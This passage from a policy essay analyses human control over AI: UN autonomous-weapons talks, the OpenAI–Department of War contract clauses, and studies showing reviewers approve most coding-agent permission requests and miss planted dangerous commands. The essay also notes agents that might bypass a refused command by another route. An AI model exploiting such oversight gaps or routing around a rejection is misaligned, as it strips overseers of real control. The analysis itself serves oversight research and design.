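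The ICRC still wants stricter limits than the draft contained. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The paper also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus temporarily carrying troops can be a lawful target, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

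### The dispute over word order

At the experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over whether to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. In its view, people can exercise judgment through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The UK added that human mechanisms are only part of the controls that may be needed.

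Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway's delegate was also sceptical of the change, arguing that technology lets people delegate more and more tasks, and that humans must be able to both make judgments and apply them to the weapon.

The chair's draft also contained a condition that probably mattered more. Humans could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack will comply with the law. Pakistan warned that this determination could replace control. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. The commander could decide in good faith that the drones' attack would comply with the law, and so satisfy the paragraph without being able to constrain them.

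Human responsibility does not guarantee human control after launch. A careful commander with no recall signal can answer for the decision to launch, but can do nothing when a school bus drives into the valley at 9:00.

Israel disliked the same condition for the opposite reason, that it might require a human determination for each use. Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control and would be unworkable in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. For example, a missile flying at 900 metres per second and detected 18 kilometres away will hit in 20 seconds.

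Norway read Ireland's wording differently, arguing that if the law requires a judgment at some point, a person must be able to apply that judgment to the system at that point. This reading addresses much of Singapore's concern. A warship's crew may not need to make a fresh judgment during those 20 seconds if they have already checked that no civilian aircraft are nearby. The commander in the valley may need to make one, because the facts may change over six hours.

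### Design and command, or the moment of firing

Several states think a rule should concentrate on decisions made before anyone fires. The UK warned that focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life would miss other forms of governance that support lawful conduct. An earlier chair's summary, in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, similarly allowed for humans to exercise responsibility in various ways across a weapon's life cycle.

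This argument is persuasive for air defence. Engineers have months to test whether the system can distinguish a missile from an airliner, and commanders can decide in advance where and when it may fire. An operator with 20 seconds has little chance of correcting their mistakes, and may only become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for them.

But a decision can go out of date between launch and strike. Norway accepted that deciding before activation is sometimes enough, but pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war. That duty requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Bangladesh and Nigeria worried that "indirect" control could become merely procedural or nominal.

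How long a commander's determination stays accurate depends on the target. Suppose the drones may attack buses and lorries that were carrying troops at 6:00, and each vehicle has a 10% chance per hour of returning to civilian use. By noon, about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) will have done so. A one-hour limit would keep the figure to 10%. Tanks are hardly ever put to civilian use, so a six-hour limit is much less dangerous if the drones attack only tanks. A drafter should set the time limit according to how quickly the facts behind the commander's judgment can change. Norway also wanted to keep a limit on the number of engagements before someone has to authorise the weapon again.

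Holding designers responsible also requires a rule that covers design. The experts' final report no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). This weakens the case for relying on earlier decisions, because some of the most important ones are made during design and development.

### The UN decision of November 2026

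The experts adopted that report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told other delegates that it included a requirement of "control and human judgment", with the terms in the order that Israel and the UK preferred. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records this.

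Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but criticised other changes that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on. These changes removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing traceability harms responsibility as much as control, because an investigator who cannot reconstruct why a drone struck an ambulance may be unable to tell whether the designer or the commander made the mistake.

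States also disagree about what the agreed words mean. Turkey said, in a separate United Nations transcript, that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. A state that can make that choice has accepted little more than it did in 2019.

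By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's voting members, a majority of that group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations before the November conference, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

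On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". A group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Unlike the 2019 principles, the decision commits states to work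 on a text, but national policies will have more effect on what armed forces do until at least 2028.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) first issued in 2012. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that the directive does not prohibit either kind of weapon.

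The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The commander in the valley could therefore comply without approving any individual strike, provided the drones had passed the required tests and the limits on them were suitable.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces put them into use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. This approval covers a type of weapon rather than a particular attack. The directive also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the laws of war, but it leaves the amount of human control in each attack to judgment.

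The department revised the directive on 25 January 2023 and kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI's contract still cited that version in February 2026. But the directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### The agreement between OpenAI and the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, directed it to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for classified work.

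OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listed "human responsibility for the use of force" among the company's main safety principles and said that it applies to autonomous weapons too. Like the UN's 2019 principle, which it closely resembles, this does not require a person to approve each strike. Altman's wording also assumes that autonomous weapons may be used.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states a red line: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The prohibition in the contract language it publishes is narrower. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", except to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

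Because of its last condition, the clause restricts the department's use of the system only where law or policy requires human control. The directive, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires "human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control. The department could therefore argue that the directive never triggers the clause. OpenAI could reply that "human control" was meant to include the judgment the directive requires. Even then, the commander's launch order might satisfy the clause.

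The word "independently" leaves another loophole. If an OpenAI model ranked the vehicles in the valley and a separate program on each drone chose when to fire, the department could argue that the model had not directed the weapons independently.

The same sentence covers other "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker", but again only where existing law or policy requires that approval. The clause does not add a duty to get prior approval or require the department to name the person responsible for a strike.

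### OpenAI's defence

Besides relying on the contract, OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, because a weapon that depended on the cloud would stop working if it lost its connection.

OpenAI also keeps control of its "safety stack", the training and software that limit what its models will do. This includes programs called classifiers that check how people use a model, and OpenAI can update them. Engineers with security clearance help the government use the models, and safety researchers remain "in the loop". OpenAI thinks other companies have instead relied mainly on usage policies. It says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

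As part of its defence, OpenAI also argues that AI companies need to work closely with the democratic process and that the people defending the country should have the best tools. It opposed the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms.

These safeguards do more than a promise would, because OpenAI can block a prohibited request before the model answers it. But they check how the model is used, not what happens on the battlefield. A source who knew about the companies' negotiations with the Pentagon, quoted by the Verge and cited by Transformer, said that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike, or block an action that the government considered legal. OpenAI's researchers are in the loop to help and improve the systems, not to approve attacks as a commander would.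 Altman reportedly told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It does not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and the company offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. It also reportedly submitted a proposal to a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms.

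Amodei objected that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A responsibility rule does not solve this problem, because naming a commander does not make a model better at telling soldiers from children. Transformer draws a comparison with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed years of driving data and testing and still work only in carefully mapped places. Nobody had tested general-purpose models on battlefields in that way. Amodei was judging the models of early 2026. Later models could be reliable enough, but the department would need to test them in realistic conditions to show this.

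Anthropic also doubted that the contract terms it had seen would preserve its red lines, and it rejected OpenAI's distinction between the cloud and the edge. Some drones in Ukraine recognise targets with a small onboard computer, while other processing takes place in the cloud. A model in a data centre could therefore choose where a swarm searches and which vehicles to prioritise, even if each drone made the final decision to strike. This is a strong argument against OpenAI's claim that cloud deployment makes powering autonomous weapons impossible, but it does not show that the department planned to use OpenAI's models this way.

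Anthropic's approach also has a drawback, because it lets a company decide which weapons are reliable enough. Elected governments usually make that judgment, and the public cannot vote a company out. However, a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the department can still buy another one.

### The legal criticism of the contract

OpenAI claimed that the contract would keep today's standards in place even if the government later changed its laws or policies. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law in force when the parties signed. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that the published language does not have this effect.

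They first argue that the wording of such a conditional prohibition adds little to the permission for "all lawful purposes". The citation of Directive 3000.09 only describes what the directive requires and does not make its 2023 text a term of the contract. Parties can preserve the law as of a particular date with a "freezing clause", but OpenAI published none.

Howard and Versweyveld also cite a series of Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railway gave a couple called Mottley free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court ruled in 1911 that the couple could not enforce the agreement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had promised to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as showing that the promise covered the law as it changed over time.

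The argument from the wording is stronger than the one from the cases. The Mottleys lost because a new law prohibited what the railway had promised. But if the department relaxed its directive, the new policy would only permit more autonomous weapons, and a contract can prohibit a use that the law permits. The savings banks in *Winstar* also won their claim that the government had broken its contracts. A clear promise not to use OpenAI's models in autonomous weapons might therefore give the company a remedy, even if it could not stop Congress from changing the law.

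The published clause contains no such promise. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI notes that the department can change its policies whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee that most of the language after "all lawful use" was "window dressing". On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added an explicit prohibition on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, but OpenAI announced no similar addition on weapons. A drafter who wanted lasting human control would have to define it in the contract, without referring to later policies.

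### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been much more willing to require a human decision for nuclear weapons. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The President both decides whether to launch nuclear weapons and answers for the decision, so a human-in-the-loop rule and a responsibility rule mostly require the same thing. Delay is also easier to accept than in air defence, because launch decisions are extremely rare and a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. But if missiles are already on their way, the President may have only minutes to decide.

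The word "informing" extends the policy to the warnings and advice that reach the President. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. If software had passed the warning on as confirmed, Soviet leaders would still have been in the loop, but they would have had false information and very little time.

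In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This gives human involvement a basis in statute, but as a statement of policy with no penalty attached. A stricter bill, which was introduced in 2023 but did not become law, would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

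In November 2024, President Biden of the United States and President Xi of China affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provided no way to check whether either country complied, and it did not cover conventional weapons such as drones.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but involvement is a weaker requirement than control, because an analyst who reads a list of targets is involved in a decision without controlling it. China's account of the talks used the phrase "always under human control" for AI in general. No written statement released afterwards included the agreement Bessent described,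 so it is unclear whether a human would have to approve a strike or only take some part in planning it.

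## Checking that the responsible person can do the job

A commander, a claims handler or a software developer can be fully responsible for what an AI system does and still fail to notice its mistakes. Studies of doctors, bankers, recruiters and software testers have found large differences in how well people check AI decisions. Radiologists are usually right when they disagree with a diagnostic tool, while testers in one experiment approved about six in seven dangerous commands. A rule that only requires a named person to review an action could therefore lead to a good check or almost no check at all.

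### Radiologists who overrule a diagnostic tool

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists worked with an AI tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists overrode the tool in about 2% of cases, and when they did, they were right nearly nine times in ten. The tool by itself would have missed hundreds of confirmed clots.

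AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, a news article on an earlier presentation of this research, reports that radiologists and the tool disagreed on 708 of 32,501 scans, or 2.18%. Experts who reviewed the disagreements sided with the radiologist in 545 cases (77%, well below nine in ten) and with the tool in 163 (23%). When the tool reported a clot and the radiologist did not, the tool was right 37% of the time, so a hospital would do well to get a second opinion before dismissing an alert.

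We can't tell from either figure what share of the tool's mistakes the radiologists caught, because both figures leave out every scan that the radiologist and the tool both got wrong. If there were 100 such scans, the radiologists caught 545 of the tool's 645 mistakes, or 84%. If there were 1,000, they caught 545 of 1,545, or 35%. To find the real rate, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the scans on which the two agreed.

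*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large academic health system that introduced a tool for the same condition. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results but only 84% of its alerts. A single overall agreement rate would not have shown this difference.

They rejected 30% of the alerts in the first year and only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell which. Patients' death rates hardly changed, which is reassuring, but a few extra missed clots would be hard to see in the death rate of everyone scanned.

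They also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Radiologists who inspected about 8% of alerts and those who inspected about 45% both agreed with the tool's positive findings 81% of the time. A hospital that looked only at agreement could not tell the doctors who mostly bypassed the tool from those who examined its findings closely.

### Requests from coding agents

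Software developers get far more permission requests than radiologists get alerts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

One likely reason for the difference is that a plan usually describes what the agent intends to do, while a request may show only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to their files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

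The 97% figure also leaves out actions the agent never asks about. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that automatically approve certain commands. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching the work.

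Even careful people may check only part of what an agent does. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A developer might read every line of a new program but not notice that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it, because opening the file leaves no trace in the code. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent the whole profession.

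Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This suggests that telling reviewers about the dangers is not enough to make them check. It doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also have more requests to get through.

### Why a high approval rate can be misleading

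Anthropic thinks that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking without reading. That may well be true, but the rate alone can't show it. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of safe requests that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

rejection rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only about one of the dangerous ones. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, which looks even more like careless approval.

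A high rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. Users may reject 39% of plans because they find mistakes or have changed their minds about what they want. To judge a reviewer, we need to know *d* and *f* separately. The most direct way to measure them is to give the reviewer cases with known answers.

Anthropic tested whether people would catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

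Anthropic used this result to promote an automated check as a replacement for most permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, and developers whose own files were at risk might have looked harder. Still, this is much better evidence of failed review than the 97% approval rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes most sense if they review only a few, because detection fell as the number of requests grew.

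### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so the approval by itself doesn't prove automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure. The person makes a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, and the measure counts only cases where they change a correct judgment to match wrong advice. For example, it would count a claims handler who correctly decides that a policy covers a kitchen fire, then changes her mind when she sees that the agent refused the claim.

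Another way to reduce this ambiguity is to use easy cases, which most people would get right alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for people's experience with AI, their beliefs about it and their scores in practice rounds. The academy selects its students as well as training them, so the comparison doesn't show that training would lower the public's rate to 8.3%.

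The effort needed to disagree with the AI system also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. People are therefore likely to give more wrong approvals if an approval screen requires one click to agree and a page of explanation to refuse.

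People can also give good advice too little weight. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Researchers asked 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, about half from banking and half from human resources, to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Each professional saw 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans.

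The applicants were 528 real people who had already done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The researchers could therefore pay each professional according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, the professionals chose the one with the higher grade only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one.

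Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The generic system still influenced them. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair system treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic system favoured men. So a reviewer can override a system quite often and still pass on its bias.

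The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but in this study the warning did not prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on their decisions and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Learning that she had turned down 30 well-qualified women could help a recruiter more than a general warning.

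### Does accountability make people check more carefully?

Supporters of responsibility rules hope people will check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but the most direct experiments are old and concern aviation.

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that telling them they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. In a 2000 laboratory experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, however, people who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation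 errors.

What reviewers have to answer for probably affects how carefully they check. If an insurer asks its claims handlers to explain every mistaken payment but never a mistaken refusal, they have a reason to check payments closely and approve refusals quickly. A rule should make reviewers answer for how well they check each decision, whichever way it goes.

Responsible people may also give the system less freedom. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who were willing to accept less AI autonomy in tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. This finding doesn't show how many mistakes they would find. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had money at stake and still didn't make better choices with AI advice than without it. This suggests that motivation is not enough, although being paid for a result is different from having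 to explain a decision.

Accountability could therefore improve checking somewhat, especially if the person expects to have to explain how accurate they were. But none of these experiments shows that naming an overloaded reviewer as the responsible person lets them detect a dangerous command hidden in a script.

### The mathematics of a human in the loop

Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to see how much an arrangement lets a person contribute, before anyone tests how well that person performs. They treat the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer.

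They call a question to the human a "real query" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count. Their three classes then depend on the number of real queries:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. Unless the person stops it, the machine computes a total function, meaning that its output depends only on its input.
- In an endpoint action there is exactly one, and the person's answer becomes the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
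- In an involved interaction there is more than one, and possibly no fixed limit. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

A designer can use this definition to spot a fake choice. Suppose the insurer's agent asks a handler whether a fire was accidental but refuses the claim whatever she answers. This is not a real query, because her answer can't change the result. An assessor could detect this by running the same claim twice with different answers.

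The mathematics does not account for everything that limits a person. Twenty yes-or-no questions can produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different sets of answers. A machine could present them all in one list and treat the person's choice as an endpoint action. This can be computationally equivalent to asking the questions separately, but no one could use the list. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people have limits that abstract oracles do not.

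They therefore add five categories of failure, which the insurer could meet in the following ways:

- **Machine:** the agent misreads an exclusion in the policy.
- **Process:** the handler has no time to read the file, or sees it only after the refusal has gone out.
- **Interface:** the screen shows the agent's conclusion but not the clause behind it.
- **Human:** the handler is tired or trusts the agent too much.
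- **Outside pressure:** her employer or the law expects her to catch mistakes that nobody could catch.

Several of these failures can occur together. Before the fatal Uber crash in 2018, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes. The test driver had nothing to do in that time, but the company expected the driver's hands to hover over the wheel throughout. The software had no category for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, so it kept changing its classification of the person ahead. The driver took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact. Better driver training would have addressed only some of these failures.

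Chiodo and colleagues recommend more involved interaction where possible. They argue that each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, so a long exchange breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. This is plausible, but they report no experiment comparing the three classes. They also accept that long exchanges can tire people, and that many small questions may hide how little influence the person has. The difference between the radiologists and Anthropic's testers fits their argument, since a radiologist can write a different diagnosis while a tester could mostly say yes or no. But the radiologists were also experts who could look at the scan themselves, which could also explain the difference.

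More interaction can help explain a decision but make it harder to assign responsibility, a trade-off they call unavoidable. This holds when responsibility depends on what caused the decision, because after 15 questions and answers it may be impossible to tell which answer led to a refusal. The trade-off is weaker when a rule names the responsible person in advance, because that person, such as the head of claims, can still answer for the whole exchange.

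Courts can also award compensation without identifying a single cause. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases in which workers developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the court divided the compensation according to each employer's share of the exposure.

### Negligence and the cost of a better check

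A court may have to decide whether a company did enough to make human review work. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Harvard *Journal of Law & Technology*'s Digest, proposes to answer this with the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

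*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the insurer could, for £10 per claim, make handlers record their own decision before they see the agent's. If this lowered the chance of wrongly refusing a £180,000 claim by one in 1,000, it would prevent an average loss of 0.001 × £180,000 = £180. Because that is more than the £10 cost, skipping the precaution would be negligent under the formula. Here *P* must be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. If handlers typed "agree" without reading the file, that reduction would be close to zero, and the £10 would prevent almost no loss.

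Htin argues that the burden is often undefined for AI. When a hospital uses a tool because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, a doctor may be unable to verify its findings by looking at the same image. This is a good reason not to rely on a second look at the image, but other tests, such as a biopsy, can check the finding without the doctor having to see the pattern.

Htin proposes three sets of duties to define the burden. The deployer would have to design the work around what people can do. This includes "friction roles", which slow the decision so the person has to think. A judge might have to enter her reasoning before seeing a risk score, and then explain any difference between the two. The deployer would also have to train people for failures as well as normal use. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its automatic throttle malfunctioned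 and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

The developer would have to show that people can oversee its system. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer had been negligent unless the developer could prove it had followed a recognised risk management standard. The developer and the deployer would both have to monitor the system after release, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would give courts better estimates of *P* over time.

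The proof that Htin would accept is the weak point, because a developer could follow every step of a standard and document it perfectly while the people using its approval screen caught 14% of dangerous commands. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum described this difficulty in a 2025 paper on testing compliance with human oversight rules. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective. Tests of whether oversight works take more resources and depend on the context, and it is unclear when a company should repeat them. A sensible compromise would be to use a checklist for low-risk systems and to require measured results when a rule relies on a person to stop serious harm.

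### A test for the reviewer

Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from other researchers: the overseer needs to understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. Baum and Laux similarly argue that occupying the right position is not enough without capacity, information and authority. For the insurer's claims handlers, these ideas and the experiments suggest a test with five parts:

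| Requirement | What an assessor checks | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The handler can open the policy and the fire report | She sees only the agent's summary |
| Time | She can read the file at her normal workload, including late in the day | She approves claims faster than anyone could read them |
| Competence | She finds the kinds of mistakes this agent makes | Her only evidence is a training certificate |
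| Authority to refuse | She can reject the agent's proposal without penalty or much extra work | Rejections count against her targets |
| Detection | She catches planted mistakes without rejecting too many correct proposals | She misses most of them, or rejects nearly everything |

Whether a person has independent information depends partly on when they see the system's output. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form a judgment separately from a system and people who think through the system. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, the tool moved flagged scans to the top of the queue and marked the suspicious area, so the radiologist could see the tool's result before forming an opinion. These alerts probably help urgent patients, but they make the radiologist's opinion less independent. A hospital could keep the alerts and have a second doctor read a random sample of scans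 without them.

More time alone may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias. A minimum review time can make checking possible, but an assessor should still measure whether people use that time to check.

The responsible person should have the authority to reject an entire approach as well as a single action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between these two kinds of rejection. If a developer refuses a command that deletes a database, the agent should not be free to empty it with a different command.

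To measure how well handlers detect mistakes, the insurer could take closed claims where it knows the right answer and change one detail, such as the exclusion that the agent cites. It would then mix these claims into the handlers' normal work, while software stopped any decision on them from reaching a customer. It would also need to include correct proposals, because a handler who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake. The planted mistakes should be rare and resemble real ones. If one claim in five were a test, handlers would probably look harder than usual.

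A short test gives only a rough estimate of a handler's detection rate. If she catches 9 out of 10 planted mistakes, her true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, at 95% confidence. If she catches 45 out of 50, the range narrows to 78% to 97%. An insurer could find out sooner whether a screen works by combining the results of handlers who use it, although the average might hide one handler who misses nearly everything.

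The pass mark should depend on how much harm the missed cases would do. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refusals a year and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Handlers who caught 90% of these errors would still wrongly refuse 20 families. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would wrongly refuse about 173. The insurer might accept 20 if families could appeal quickly, but it could hardly call the handlers a safeguard if they missed 173.

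If handlers fail the test, the insurer should first check whether the workload, the screen or the agent caused the failure. Disciplining whoever missed the most planted mistakes could create another moral crumple zone. Until the results improve, the insurer could stop the agent from proposing the kinds of refusals that handlers get wrong.

People who set limits in advance also need to be tested. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote policies for the agent. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. A head of claims who answers for the agent's limits should therefore have to show that they work. The insurer could plant the same mistake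 in 40 of 1,000 simulated claims, then check whether the limits stop the resulting refusals and, if they don't, whether the head of claims notices the pattern.

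## One payments agent under four kinds of rule

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent for 20,000 payment actions a day. Most are refunds, but the agent also pays suppliers, makes large transfers and changes suppliers' saved bank details. All the figures are illustrative, including the assumptions that one action in 1,000 is wrong and that each wrong action loses the whole amount.

| Actions | Number a day | Average amount at stake | Wrong actions a day | Average loss a day |
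|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 19,000 | £80 | 19 | £1,520 |
| Supplier payments | 950 | £2,000 | 0.95 | £1,900 |
| Large transfers and changes of bank details | 50 | £200,000 | 0.05 | £10,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 20 | £13,420 |

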